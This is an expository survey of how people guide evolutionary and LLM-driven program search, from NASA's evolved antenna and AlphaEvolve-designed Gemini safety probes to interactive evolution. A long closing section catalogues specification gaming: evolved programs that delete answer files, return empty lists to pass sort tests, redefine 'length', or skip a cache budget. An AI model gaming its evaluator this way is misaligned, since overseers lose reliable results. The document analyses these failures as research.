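The AI ratio is more useful as a question than as a number. We can ask how much human work a result needed compared with the work needed to get a similar result by hand. We can also compare the result with the first generation, which Koza and Poli describe as a blind random search. Koza observes that the best candidate in that generation often has only a few working parts. If the final design is far better, the search has added something that the ingredients alone didn't provide.

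### An evolved antenna for NASA

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission (ST5) is an unusually good test, because engineers also designed an antenna for it by conventional means and the requirements changed partway through. A team led by Jason Lohn at NASA's Ames Research Center evolved the main communication antennas for the mission's three small satellites, which launched in March 2006.

The engineers specified the transmitting and receiving frequencies, how well the antenna had to match the radio's electronics, its maximum size and weight, and the directions in which it had to work, originally between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical axis. They also wrote two encodings. One described a single bent wire arm as a list of numbers and copied it to make four identical arms. The other was a small program with commands to extend, turn and branch the wire. A physics simulator calculated each antenna's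 performance, and the fitness function turned the results into a score.

The best designs looked like badly bent paper clips. Nobody had drawn these shapes or worked out the angles of the bends. The team built and tested the best antenna from each encoding, and both outperformed the contractor's hand-designed antenna. The team reported that the first evolved antenna took about three person-months of work and the conventional one about five. That is a worthwhile saving, but three person-months of work is much more than virtually no guidance.

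Then mission planners moved the satellites to a lower orbit, so the antenna also had to work closer to the vertical axis, including straight up. The old fitness function would still have given the old designs the same high scores, and further evolution would not have revealed the problem. The engineers rewrote the fitness function. They also understood that four identical arms cancel each other's signal straight up, so they changed the encoding to search for single-arm antennas.

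With these changes, the team had new antennas in less than a month, and one design flew on all three satellites. Being able to redesign the antenna this quickly, by reusing the simulator and most of the software, is perhaps the best argument for the method. But people still had to notice that the goal had changed, express the new goal as a score and rule out a family of shapes.

### Designing probes for Gemini

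Twenty years later, the candidates can be programs and a language model can write the changes, but people still have to do substantial preparation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes for Google's language model Gemini. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It takes much less computation than having a second language model read every request. But it is hard for a probe to catch an attack hidden in a very long prompt without also flagging harmless prompts.

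The search began with an attention probe, which learns which parts of a prompt to give more weight. One large AlphaEvolve job generated and tested about 2,500 probe architectures. The researchers took two programs from it, one from early in the run and one from the end. The early program used the strongest signal anywhere in the prompt, so that a long harmless passage couldn't dilute it. The researchers had also developed this idea by hand.

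| Probe | Overall test error | Attacks missed in long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe (starting point) | 3.53% | 87.88% |
| AlphaEvolve, end of run | 2.53% | 4.76% |
| Selected hand-designed probe | 2.64% | 3.03% |
| Hand-designed variant | 2.50% | 1.73% |

The evolved probe was much better than the starting point and about as good as the best hand-designed ones. The selected hand-designed probe beat it in 51% of repeated resamplings of the results. The comparison slightly favours the evolved probe, because the search used some long prompts for scoring, while the researchers used none to train or tune the hand-designed probes. Kramár and colleagues argue that serious contamination is unlikely because the evolved probe also had strong results with another model and other data.

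The figure of 2,500 architectures says little about how much work people did. Kramár and colleagues describe a typical project as follows:

1. They designed the evaluator and the rest of the environment.
2. They ran a small trial and checked its results on held-out measures that the search didn't optimise.
3. They worked out why those results lagged behind the optimised scores.
4. They started a larger run, fixed new computing bottlenecks, and continued in the same way.

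They write that building and improving the environment involves a large overhead. They recommend that anyone using such a system do several runs of increasing size.

Noise was a recurring problem. A probe's score depends partly on the random numbers used to start its training, so a mediocre architecture can get a lucky score. If 2,500 equally good probes had normally distributed noise in their scores, the best score would be about 3.5 standard deviations too high. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early drop in the measured error came partly from such luck. They reduced the noise by training each candidate several times. Averaging four scores halves the noise but requires four times as many training runs.

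The researchers also changed how they measured error after running the search. The final measure weights false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. An earlier version used a ratio of 50 to 1, which they dropped after seeing that the probes missed too many attacks. Under that version, the evolved probe's test error was 0.96%, slightly worse than the attention probe's 0.94%, so the search looks like a clear success only under the final weighting. Only a person can decide which weighting reflects the real harm of a missed attack.

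The researchers' written instructions also had a lasting effect. Late in the run, the best programs contained comments about obscure ideas such as "Holographic Attention". The researchers suspect that these came from one of their own prompts, which asked the language model for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of.

### Evolution without a fitness function

All these systems need a person to define a score. The biologist Thomas Ray tried to do without a score in Tierra, a program he created around 1990. Tierra fills a block of computer memory with short programs that copy themselves. Random errors occasionally change their instructions, and when the memory fills up, the system deletes programs to make room. Programs that leave more copies become more common, without any function to score them.

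Ray wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long. Its descendants included parasites about 45 instructions long, which had lost the code for copying themselves and used that of neighbouring programs instead. Other programs then evolved resistance to the parasites. Ray had not specified either strategy as a goal.

But he had made many other choices. He wrote the ancestor, set the error rates and designed a small machine language in which a random change was less likely to ruin a program. He also had the system delete older programs first and move those that caused errors closer to the front of the deletion queue.

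Ray's choice of how to allocate processor time, for example, can work like a fitness function. If every program gets the same amount of time, one with 40 instructions can copy itself about twice as often as one with 80, so short programs spread. If each program gets time in proportion to its length, short programs lose this advantage. Ray could therefore change which programs spread without writing a function to score them.

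Tierra can run unattended for as long as the computer works, and in that sense it is more autonomous than an ordinary genetic algorithm. It is also much less useful for solving a given problem, because its programs get better at surviving in Tierra. Somebody who wants a timetable would have to make survival depend on the quality of timetables, which would bring back a fitness function.

### Systems that change their own code

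Some recent systems rewrite parts of the search itself rather than only adjusting its numerical settings. AlphaEvolve can optionally evolve the instructions in its own prompts alongside the programs. EvoX, one of the three evolutionary systems in the token-budget comparison by Oved and colleagues, also evolves its search strategy, which is the set of rules for choosing earlier programs and deciding how to change them. It can replace a strategy when progress stalls, as a person watching the run might otherwise do.

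The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, evolves coding agents that edit their own source code. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, run commands and write programs. The system takes an agent from its archive and gives it records of tasks it failed. The agent proposes an improvement and implements it in its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

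After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of a set of software-repair tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. People didn't write the individual changes, which included better tools for viewing and editing files. However, the underlying language model stayed the same, and the agents couldn't edit the tests or the procedure for choosing parents. The researchers had also picked a convenient goal, because an agent that gets better at programming may also get better at reprogramming itself.

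*Hyperagents*, a 2026 paper by some of the same researchers, removes one of these restrictions. Its agents can also rewrite the part of their code that proposes improvements, and the team applied them to tasks other than programming, such as reviewing scientific papers. People still chose the tasks and how to score them.

None of these systems sets its own ultimate goal. Letting a system edit its evaluator wouldn't by itself change this, because selection would then favour whichever evaluator gave the highest scores. An evaluator that awarded every program 100 points would win immediately. To prevent this, the system would need some other standard for comparing evaluators, which somebody would have to supply.

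Systems that invent their own tasks have the same limitation. POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues at Uber published in 2019, creates obstacle courses for simulated walking robots while it evolves controllers to cross them. POET keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current robots. The researchers wrote that rule and also decided that the robots should walk.

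## What does human intervention add, and what does it cost?

A person who intervenes in a run can notice things the fitness function leaves out. But people are slower and less consistent than a program, so it matters what kind of help they give and how often.

The most demanding kind of intervention is judging candidates, where a person's opinion replaces the fitness function. In a search with several goals, the person may only need to state a preference between them. For instance, a delivery firm could look at the Pareto front halfway through a run and ask for more plans with fewer than 30 late parcels.

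People can also add or remove candidates. Takagi's (2001) survey, *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, describes a system that searches for the tightest bond between biological molecules. After several generations, a person joins two molecules by hand in virtual reality and adds the result to the population. A user can redirect the search too, for example by dividing a long tour of cities into shorter ones for the algorithm to solve separately.

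Sometimes a person has to stop the run and rewrite the goal. In another of Takagi's examples, a head nurse finds a computed rota unacceptable for a reason that the fitness function does not cover. The nurse adds the missing constraint and the search starts again. This can be a very efficient use of a person's time, because a new constraint affects every later candidate rather than the single candidate that a judgement usually affects.

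### Interactive evolution

Interactive evolution lets a person judge the candidates during the run. Takagi traces the research to Richard Dawkins, who in 1986 bred insect-like line drawings called biomorphs. His program showed him mutated versions of a drawing, he chose one he liked, and the program then mutated that one. Researchers have since used the method for melodies, industrial design and the fitting of hearing aids.

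The method suits goals that people can recognise but can't define. Someone may hear that a hearing aid sounds wrong without knowing which settings to change. Such goals are also easier to reach in one respect, because sounds the user can't tell apart are equally acceptable, so the search only has to find a good region rather than a single best point.

In one experiment, participants had to light a computer-generated woman so that she made a particular impression. They could set three lights by hand or use an interactive genetic algorithm. The algorithm helped people with little or no experience of lighting design, but it made no significant difference to experienced designers, who knew what they wanted and could set the lights directly. The experiment can't show what a person adds to an algorithm, because this algorithm had nothing to optimise without somebody's judgement.

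### The cost in time and attention

Suppose a user spends 5 seconds judging each of 20 candidates per generation. Twenty generations require 400 judgements, which take about 33 minutes. A run of 100,000 evaluations is routine for a program, but at the same pace it would take a person 139 hours, or about three and a half working weeks.

Takagi reports that 10 to 20 generations are usually the most that users can manage. The population also has to be small enough to fit on a screen. Sounds are even harder to evaluate, because users have to compare each one with their memory of the earlier ones.

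Researchers have tried to make each judgement less tiring. Users were significantly less tired when they rated candidates on a scale with a few broad levels instead of 100. The coarser scores slowed the search noticeably only after tens or hundreds of generations, and people rarely continue that long.

Other improvements worked in computer tests but didn't clearly help people. One program predicted the user's ratings and displayed the candidates roughly in order of predicted rating. Its predictions were good in simulations, but it didn't significantly reduce fatigue in tests with people. A faster search method did well on standard test functions, but it didn't significantly reduce fatigue when people used it to draw faces.

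### Getting more from a few choices

Another approach is to ask the user for a few judgements and predict the rest. One system in Takagi's survey predicts the ratings of 200 candidates from their similarity to those the user has already rated, and shows only the ten most promising. Other systems train a neural network on the user's choices. Some begin with a network trained on another person's choices, which saves time if the two people have similar tastes but can misdirect the search if they don't.

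Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, use a simpler model. The user sees nine candidates from a population of 100 and picks the best. The program then scores all the candidates by their similarity to that pick. For strings of 100 bits, the score is

score = 100 − number of bits that differ from the pick

In a test on OneMax, where the goal is a string of all ones, a simulated user counted the ones in each string and always picked the string with the most. The program had no access to this count and scored each 100-bit string by how many positions matched the user's pick. If the pick has 60 ones, an exact copy scores 100, but the all-ones string differs in 40 places and scores only 60. The population therefore gathers around the pick, and progress depends on the user noticing a slightly better string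 next time.

After 20 picks, the best string had 70 ones on average, compared with about 50 in a random string. An ordinary interactive genetic algorithm with ten candidates did about as well after 20 generations, but it needed 200 ratings. Quiroz and colleagues call this a tenfold reduction in user feedback. A real user would still have to look at nine candidates before each pick, or 180 in total, so the method reduces the number of decisions much more than the number of candidates viewed.

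Letting the program run for several generations between picks helped. The table shows the average number of ones when the nine displayed candidates were as varied as possible. Every run had 20 rounds of picks, so runs with longer intervals also had more generations in total.

| Generations between choices | User picks the best | User picks the best and the worst | User picks the best, with large random errors |
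|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.4 | 67.9 | 64.0 |
| 2 | 70.9 | 72.5 | 64.4 |
| 5 | 77.1 | 75.2 | 65.2 |
| 10 | 78.6 | 72.3 | 64.2 |
| 20 | 79.0 | 69.6 | 63.7 |

When the intervals between choices were long, asking for the worst candidate as well as the best made the results clearly worse, even though it gave the program more information. A likely reason is how the program combined the two choices. It gave a candidate one point for each bit that matched the best string and one for each bit that differed from the worst. Where both strings have a 1, a candidate gets one point whether it has a 1 or a 0 there. Selection therefore doesn't preserve the 1s that the two strings share, and the population can lose them before the next choice.

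The last column shows results for a simulated inconsistent user, with random errors of standard deviation 5 added to the counts. These errors removed almost all the benefit of longer intervals. Takagi cites simulations in which realistic variation in people's ratings had little effect on an interactive search. The two findings may be compatible, because the errors added here were large and a single mistaken pick in Quiroz and colleagues' method changes the scores of all 100 candidates.

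How much harm the errors did depended on which candidates the program displayed. When it showed its nine highest scorers and waited 20 generations between picks, the errors reduced the result from 74.6 to 59.6. The highest scorers tend to be alike, so the user has little chance to correct an earlier mistake. Showing a more varied selection makes such mistakes easier to correct.

*Interactive Genetic Algorithms for User Interface Layouts*, by Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, reports an earlier experiment with real people, though only three. The users evolved the colours and layout of a small software panel. Half of each candidate's score came from its similarity to the panel the user chose as best and its difference from the one they chose as worst. The other half came from style rules, such as strong contrast between buttons and background. Each user completed five sessions of 30 generations,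 making choices every 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 generations.

Choosing in every generation took about 20 of the 30 minutes needed for all five sessions. It was the most demanding arrangement, and it didn't give any of the three users their highest score. An earlier simulated user, by contrast, did best when it chose in every generation. But the score measured how closely the panels matched the users' choices and the style rules, so the highest-scoring panel may not be the one each user would have liked best.

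The experiment also revealed a source of bias. Users seemed to judge mainly by colour, but the program rewarded every feature of the panel they chose, so someone who chose a panel for its shade of blue also promoted its button order. This is much like the hitchhiking on the Royal Road functions. Asking about colour and layout separately would reduce the problem but double the number of questions.

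### Picbreeder

Picbreeder, a website that Kenneth Stanley's research group launched in 2007, divides the work among many people. A visitor sees a set of images, selects the most interesting and receives a new set of their mutated offspring. The images are drawn by small neural networks, which can become more complex over the generations. Visitors can also start from an image that somebody else has bred, called branching, so a line of descent can continue long after one person has lost patience.

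The best-known example began with another user's image of an alien face. Stanley bred new images from it, and after some generations the eyes had moved down and begun to look like wheels. He went on to breed a picture of a car. He hadn't planned to, and someone trying to make a car would have had little reason to start with an alien face. A person can notice an opportunity like this without having written a score for it in advance.

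Brian Woolley and Stanley examined this idea in 2011 by using images that people had bred on Picbreeder as targets for automatic searches. The searches evolved the same kind of networks as Picbreeder and scored candidates by their resemblance to the target, but they largely failed to reproduce the images.

This is good evidence that resemblance to a final image can be a poor guide to the steps that lead there, which is also the argument for novelty search. It is weaker evidence that human judgement improves the search, because the targets were images that people had happened to find and like. Someone asked to breed one of those images from a random start might fail too.

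### Eleven mathematicians with AlphaEvolve

If a program can score the candidates, people can spend their time on the goal. Bäuerle and colleagues studied how 11 mathematicians, all faculty members or senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe, did this with AlphaEvolve over three months. Their programming experience ranged from rarely writing code to proficiency in Python. After a 45-minute introduction, they worked on their own research problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability. They created more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each.

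That number is high because participants rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. Most expected to correct the set-up assistant's first draft. They tested it on a small scale and looked at the scores and pictures. Then they started a short search, watched it, and restarted it with a different set-up. One participant's records show a series of brief runs on the same problem before any that ran for several days.

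Bäuerle and colleagues call this process intentmaking, because participants worked out what to ask for by seeing what the system did with earlier requests. Besides rewording the prompt, they adjusted scores and penalties, as in the exchange about hyperplanes. They were learning about the mathematical problem and about how AlphaEvolve behaved at the same time.

During long runs, participants typically checked the results once a day or less. Programs could exceed 1,000 lines, so participants relied mainly on the score chart and pictures of the mathematical objects the programs produced. Some knew roughly what score they needed and could see from the chart that a run was unlikely to reach it. Others let a successful run continue to see whether a simpler solution would emerge.

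The interface also included a critique agent, a language model that checked each set-up before launch. The AlphaEvolve team had given it a list of known weaknesses that lead to specification gaming, where a program scores highly without achieving what the user wanted. Participants found the agent's warnings helpful, but gaming remained common. One program defined a new kind of list and redefined its "length". One participant said the system had often been cheating when it seemed to be doing well. The developers could list only the tricks they had already recognised, and a language model can invent others.

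All these revisions took effort to manage. Participants accumulated dozens of similar experiments and had trouble remembering how they differed. When one participant asked the assistant to change a single function, it sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluator's code.

The participants found new solutions and published several papers, but nobody ran the same problems with the original set-ups left unchanged, so we can't tell how much the revisions improved the results. Developers also advised the participants in a shared discussion channel. The participants had no strict computing budget, and someone who pays for every run might revise much less often.

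Human intervention was most clearly needed when a search exploited a loophole in its evaluator. More computing time wouldn't have closed the loophole, because selection favoured the programs that used it, so somebody had to notice the problem and change the evaluator.

### Stepping in during the run with EvoMaestro

The mathematicians mostly made changes between runs. Liang and colleagues wanted experts to be able to intervene during a run, so they began by interviewing eight engineers and researchers. They showed each participant a finished run of 50 programs in ShinkaEvolve, an existing open-source system. The participants complained of too much information, yet they couldn't easily see the idea behind each program. Most wanted some control without having to supervise every step. One doubted whether people should merge programs by hand at all, since this might go against the purpose of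 evolution.

The resulting system, EvoMaestro, lets a user suggest a change in ordinary language, merge two programs, or ban a program from becoming a parent. The user can also pause the run or advance it one program at a time.

One of the paper's co-authors used the system for about 16 hours over seven days on the task of routing traffic through a large computing cluster. After 92 programs, the best score was about 44,000. He noticed that the leading programs used at most 20 of the 50 seconds allowed, and told the language model to keep searching until just before the time limit. The next program he reported scored 44,500, and merging the earlier leader with a program that used a complementary method gave 45,000. By the end, the system had produced more than 200 programs, with a best score of 45,800.

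The unused time is a good example of what an expert can contribute. The score alone didn't reveal it, and the remedy was obvious once he had seen it. But there was no parallel run without him, and automatic evolution might have found the same improvement. Liang and colleagues present the demonstration only as an illustration, partly because the user was a co-author with a strong interest in the system.

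Twelve people then used both EvoMaestro and ShinkaEvolve's interface, for 25 minutes each and in varying order. On a seven-point scale, they rated EvoMaestro 6.20 on average for helping them understand the run, compared with 4.65 for ShinkaEvolve's interface. Their median workload score was 3.08 with EvoMaestro and 4.25 without it.

The EvoMaestro study didn't measure whether people produced better programs. With ShinkaEvolve, participants could only write down what they would have changed, so there were no steered ShinkaEvolve results to compare. The finding about understanding relies on participants' own ratings. Many of EvoMaestro's explanations come from a language model and may be wrong, and a convincing but wrong explanation could also make people feel that they understand a program.

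### Steering a search that takes hours per candidate

*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a system that improves the model behind Meta's search suggestions. A language model proposes changes to this ranking model, trains each new version, and keeps the changes that improve its score. This resembles hill climbing more than a classical genetic algorithm, because successful changes accumulate in one model. Training and testing a candidate takes about three and a half hours, so pursuing a bad idea for a few days can waste a lot of computing time.

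The engineers intervened in four ways without pausing the system:

1. They supplied new ideas when progress stalled.
2. They added failed approaches to a list of things to avoid. After eight unsuccessful attempts to tune the training method, for example, they redirected the system towards the model's structure.
3. They changed the score. The original one gave too much credit for predicting searches where the user's destination was already obvious, and its gains often didn't carry over to real use.
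4. They tightened the limits on training, so that the resulting models would be practical to deploy.

In the first version of the system, 10 of 64 experiments (15.6%) passed the acceptance test. In the later version, 325 of 1,097 (29.6%) passed. The increase doesn't show how much the engineers' help contributed, because they had also changed the score, the information given to the language model and the number of candidates tested at once. Li and colleagues say that it isn't a controlled comparison.

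The later acceptance rate also overstates how many changes were useful. A candidate had to beat a control run by at least 0.0005, the average difference the engineers had seen between earlier control runs. If this was the average absolute difference and the noise was normally distributed, a change with no effect would pass about 21% of the time.

In a test with real users, the combined changes to the model increased the number of searches by 0.23% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.38%). The new model also took longer to show results, which the score didn't take into account, and people had to decide whether the trade-off was worthwhile. The test compared the new model with the old one, so it can't separate the engineers' contribution from the system's.

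The list of things to avoid may also rule out good approaches. When results are noisy, a useful idea can fail by chance, and an approach that fails early may work after other parts of the model have changed. If nobody reviews the list, an early mistake can keep the search away from a good solution for the rest of the run.

### Comparing search with and without help

Researchers can find out what people add by running the same algorithm on the same problem with and without human help. Both versions should get the same amount of computation, and the person's time should count against the assisted version. Several experiments come close to this on small problems.

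Takagi's survey describes an experiment in which people evolved a face to match a target. Some could also lock a feature they were happy with, such as the nose, so that crossover and mutation didn't change it. Locking features made each step take 30% longer, but the whole task took less time, which means that it needed at least 23% fewer steps. The final faces were also significantly closer to the target.

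In the second, the program drew a two-dimensional map of the candidates and their scores. The user pointed to where the best solution seemed to be, and the program added a candidate from that place. On standard test functions, a population of 20 with this help improved about as quickly as an ordinary population of 100 to 1,000. A bad guess does little harm because the fitness function still scores the new candidate and selection can discard it, which makes this much safer than letting one human pick determine every score.

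In a 2014 study by Woolley and Stanley, users selected interesting behaviours from a screen and could use novelty search to fill the next generation with unusual descendants. This combination found solutions significantly faster than fully automatic methods, including novelty search alone, and the solutions were simpler.

Josh Bongard and Gregory Hornby studied a deceptive robot task in 2013. They combined an ordinary fitness function with a simulated user that steered the search away from local optima. The combination did better than either alone. But real people may add less than the simulated user did, because they get tired and their advice is less consistent.

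These comparisons are reasonably strong evidence that well-chosen help can improve a search when a person sees something the score doesn't measure. They don't measure the size of the benefit in systems like AlphaEvolve, where the evidence from Bäuerle, Liang, Li and their colleagues is mostly descriptive. A direct test could start 20 runs from the same 92 programs in the traffic-routing task, with experts steering ten of the runs. If each steered run took 16 hours of an expert's time, as the demonstration did, the test would need 160 hours of expert work. That is probably one reason why measuring how much people improved a run is harder than asking them how well they understood it.

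## Why do genetic algorithms return results nobody intended?

People often step in during a run because the highest-scoring candidate isn't what they wanted. Researchers call this mismatch specification gaming, or reward hacking, and the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve ran into it often. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because selection copies whatever scores well, regardless of how it got the score.

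### How selection favours errors in the score

Suppose a candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 random candidates scores on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 3.24 × √2 = 4.58. True value and error vary equally, so on average half of the winner's lead, about 2.29, is error.

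The winner is still much better than an average candidate. But the candidate with the highest true value would be 3.24 above the mean, so the user misses almost a third of the possible gain because of the errors. If the errors had only half the spread of the true values, they would account for a fifth of the winning score.

Searching longer doesn't change these shares, but it makes the error larger. The best of ten candidates scores about 1.1 too high, and the best of a million about 3.4 too high. Repeated measurements help if the errors are random, as when Kramár and colleagues trained each probe several times, but not if the fitness function consistently overrates a certain kind of candidate.

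A loophole is an error of this lasting kind that is rare but very large. Suppose 1 candidate in 10,000 hits one. An engineer who tries 20 designs by hand has a 0.2% chance of seeing it. A run that scores 50,000 candidates finds at least one with probability

1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 99.3%

and finds five on average. Selection does the rest, because copies of a candidate that outscores all others soon fill most of the population. The search needs to hit the loophole only once, whereas the author of the fitness function has to think of every loophole in advance.

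The calculation treats the candidates as independent, but in a real run they descend from one another. The search may therefore take longer to reach a loophole far from the starting population, or less time if candidates partway there already earn extra points.

### Measures that reward the wrong thing

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of surprising results from researchers in the field. It presents 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions, as a "greatest hits" collection. The anecdotes are good evidence of what can go wrong, but they don't show how often it does, because researchers didn't submit the runs that went as planned.

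In one of the oldest cases, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with a small neural network to move their joints. He wanted them to walk, so he scored each by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to get further.

A rough calculation with invented sizes suggests why selection for speed can produce towers that fall over instead of creatures that walk. If a rigid tower 20 metres tall tips over without slipping, its centre moves about 10 metres sideways, which averages 1 metre per second over a 10-second test. A 22-metre tower scores 10% more, so selection can improve the design by small increases in height. Walking requires several joints to move in the right order, and a creature with only some of the movements may get nowhere. Sims fixed the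 problem by letting each creature settle before he measured its speed.

Peter Krcah's attempts to evolve jumping show that closing one loophole can leave another open. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally it produced tall towers that scored well without moving. He then measured how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Motionless towers now scored zero, but a new design appeared, with a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked off and fell head first, which swung its foot high into the air. Krcah discovered this when he looked at what the creatures were doing, after the scores had suggested that jumping had improved nearly tenfold.

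### Tests that the wrong program can pass

The GenProg system evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Lehman and colleagues describe a trial at MIT Lincoln Labs in which GenProg was run on a faulty sorting program and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg returned a program that always produced an empty list. An empty list has nothing out of order, so the program passed every test.

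A complete test would also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input. Programmers can usually leave out this check, because a colleague trying to write a sorting program is unlikely to throw the numbers away. The tests were adequate for catching human mistakes, but much less adequate for checking a search that tries thousands of changes without any information about the purpose of sorting.

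In another GenProg experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the evaluator gave it a perfect score when it found nothing to compare. The other candidates then got perfect scores too, without selection spreading the loophole, because the deletion had changed the evaluation for the whole population.

The data in a test can also contain an unintended clue. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were safe to eat, and they changed which objects were safe in every generation so that networks couldn't inherit the answers. But they always alternated food and poison. The search produced networks with almost no connections, which ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

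### Simulators that get the physics wrong

Even a well-chosen measure can fail if a simulator calculates it incorrectly. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the braking when a cable catches a plane landing on an aircraft carrier. The fitness function favoured low forces on the plane and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They braked so hard that the force became too large a number for the program to store. The number rolled over to zero, as an old car's odometer does after 99,999, so the simulator recorded a crushing stop as a perfectly gentle one.

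William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They used their energy model, which they had checked carefully, as the fitness function. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the next result violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. A model can be accurate for every arrangement that physicists normally study and still give absurd energies for others. Because a genetic algorithm selects for score, it will leave the range where the model is accurate if errors outside it raise the score.

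In a simulator for soft robots, a robot's size affected how accurately it was evaluated. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search reduced the robots to a few cells, and their lowest parts then sank into the ground between time steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing them out, which let them vibrate quickly across the floor. The researchers had to raise the minimum size and change how the simulator handled the ground.

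### Requirements that experts leave out

Some results satisfy a correct measure in an accurate simulation and are still useless. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that scored twice as well as designs an earlier study had considered probably optimal. It met all the formal requirements, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Nobody had set a maximum thickness, presumably because no lens designer would have suggested a lens that thick.

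A limit on thickness is easy to add once someone has seen the design. Marc Schoenauer met a problem that was harder to fix when he tried to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. He used a standard geological criterion as the fitness function, and the search found layouts with very high scores. An expert immediately rejected them as chaotic piles of rock that nobody with experience of seismic data would accept. But an expert who can recognise an impossible layout may still struggle to write a rule that excludes every impossible layout.

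### Designs that are hard to understand or reuse

Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip, whose connections software can change. The circuit had to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But it worked only at the temperatures in his laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip. When Thompson disabled parts that weren't connected to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse. These parts were apparently influencing the rest through some subtle electromagnetic effect that a human designer would hardly have thought to use.

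Thompson's score measured what he wanted, but only on one chip in one room. A circuit that would work on any chip scored no higher than one that depended on the test chip's defects, so selection couldn't favour the more reliable design.

Evolved programs can also be hard to read because they fill up with code that does nothing, which researchers call bloat. Suppose a program has 20 instructions, of which 10 matter, and each offspring gets one random change. The change hits an instruction that matters in half of the offspring, and usually makes them worse. With 80 more useless instructions, it hits one that matters in only a tenth of them. The longer program scores no better, but more of its offspring keep its score, so it tends to spread. The same effect favours low mutation rates when each candidate carries its own rate, and neither result requires a mistake in the fitness function.

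The result of a single run is also hard to predict. Richard Lenski and colleagues studied small self-copying programs in Avida, a system for experiments on evolution. The hardest task they rewarded was determining whether two 32-bit numbers were equal. About half of the populations evolved this ability, each in a different way, using between 17 and 43 instructions. In two cases, a mutation halved the program's fitness before a later one completed the solution. Someone who understands one solution therefore can't assume that the next run's solution works the same way.

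### Surprises that were good solutions

An unexpected result can be useful. Lehman and colleagues also describe a six-legged robot that had to learn to walk despite damage. The researchers used MAP-Elites to find the fastest way of walking for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without any foot touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This gait met the researchers' request and could be useful if all six feet were broken. A rule that the robot must stay upright would have seemed reasonable, but it would have excluded this solution.

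In another experiment, simulated organisms earned points for following a trail of food and lost points for stepping off it. They could sense food beneath them and turns in the trail, but not its end, so the researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many. One run produced an organism that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end of the trail, earning a perfect score.

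The step counter is a less clear success than the elbow walk. If it always stops after the same number of steps, it would presumably fail on a trail of a different length. That is fine if the organism will always face this trail, but if the goal was to follow trails in general, the step counter exploits a regularity in the test instead of solving the problem. The score is the same in both cases, and only the researchers know which goal they had in mind.

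Testing can sometimes show whether a surprising result is a real solution or a scoring error. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a solution to a signal-routing problem, but the solution seemed to have too few rules to work. The researchers suspected an error in the scoring, so they tested the solution on every possible input and found it was always correct. It used the order in which the software applied the rules. Few real problems are small enough to test this way.

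### Cache programs that deleted nothing

Language models can make smarter changes than random mutation, but they don't fix a faulty evaluator. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to reduce the memory that language models need for long prompts. A model stores data about every token it reads. The evolved programs selected which tokens' data to keep, and the evaluator scored how well the model could still answer questions about the prompt.

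In the final comparison, each program had to discard 88% of the data. The best programs from two of four runs discarded nothing and scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 the model achieved with all its data. The evaluator never checked whether the number of tokens a program kept matched its budget.

The cause was a tiny edit that removed a short instruction from the end of a line of code. Suppose there are five tokens and a program may keep two. A standard function rearranges the list so that the two most important tokens come last, for example C, A, E, B, D. The instruction then takes the last two, B and D. Without it, the evolved programs returned all five. Poudel and colleagues added the missing check to the evaluator, restored the instruction in both programs and tested them again.

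| Program | Data kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 95.7 |
| First evolved program, before repair | 100% | 95.6 |
| Second evolved program, before repair | 100% | 95.6 |
| First evolved program, after repair | about 12% | 68.2 |
| Second evolved program, after repair | about 12% | 27.0 |
| Five existing methods | about 12% | 42.2 to 70.6 |
| Best method in the study | about 12% | 84.6 |

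The loophole had hidden a 41-point difference between the two programs. One was about as good as most existing methods, and the other was worse than all of them. Four runs are too few for a reliable rate, but if half of all runs with 500 proposals found the loophole, the rate would be about one proposal in 720. Leaving out a few characters is an ordinary programming slip, and selection was enough to make the program containing it win, so the result doesn't show that the language model was trying to cheat.

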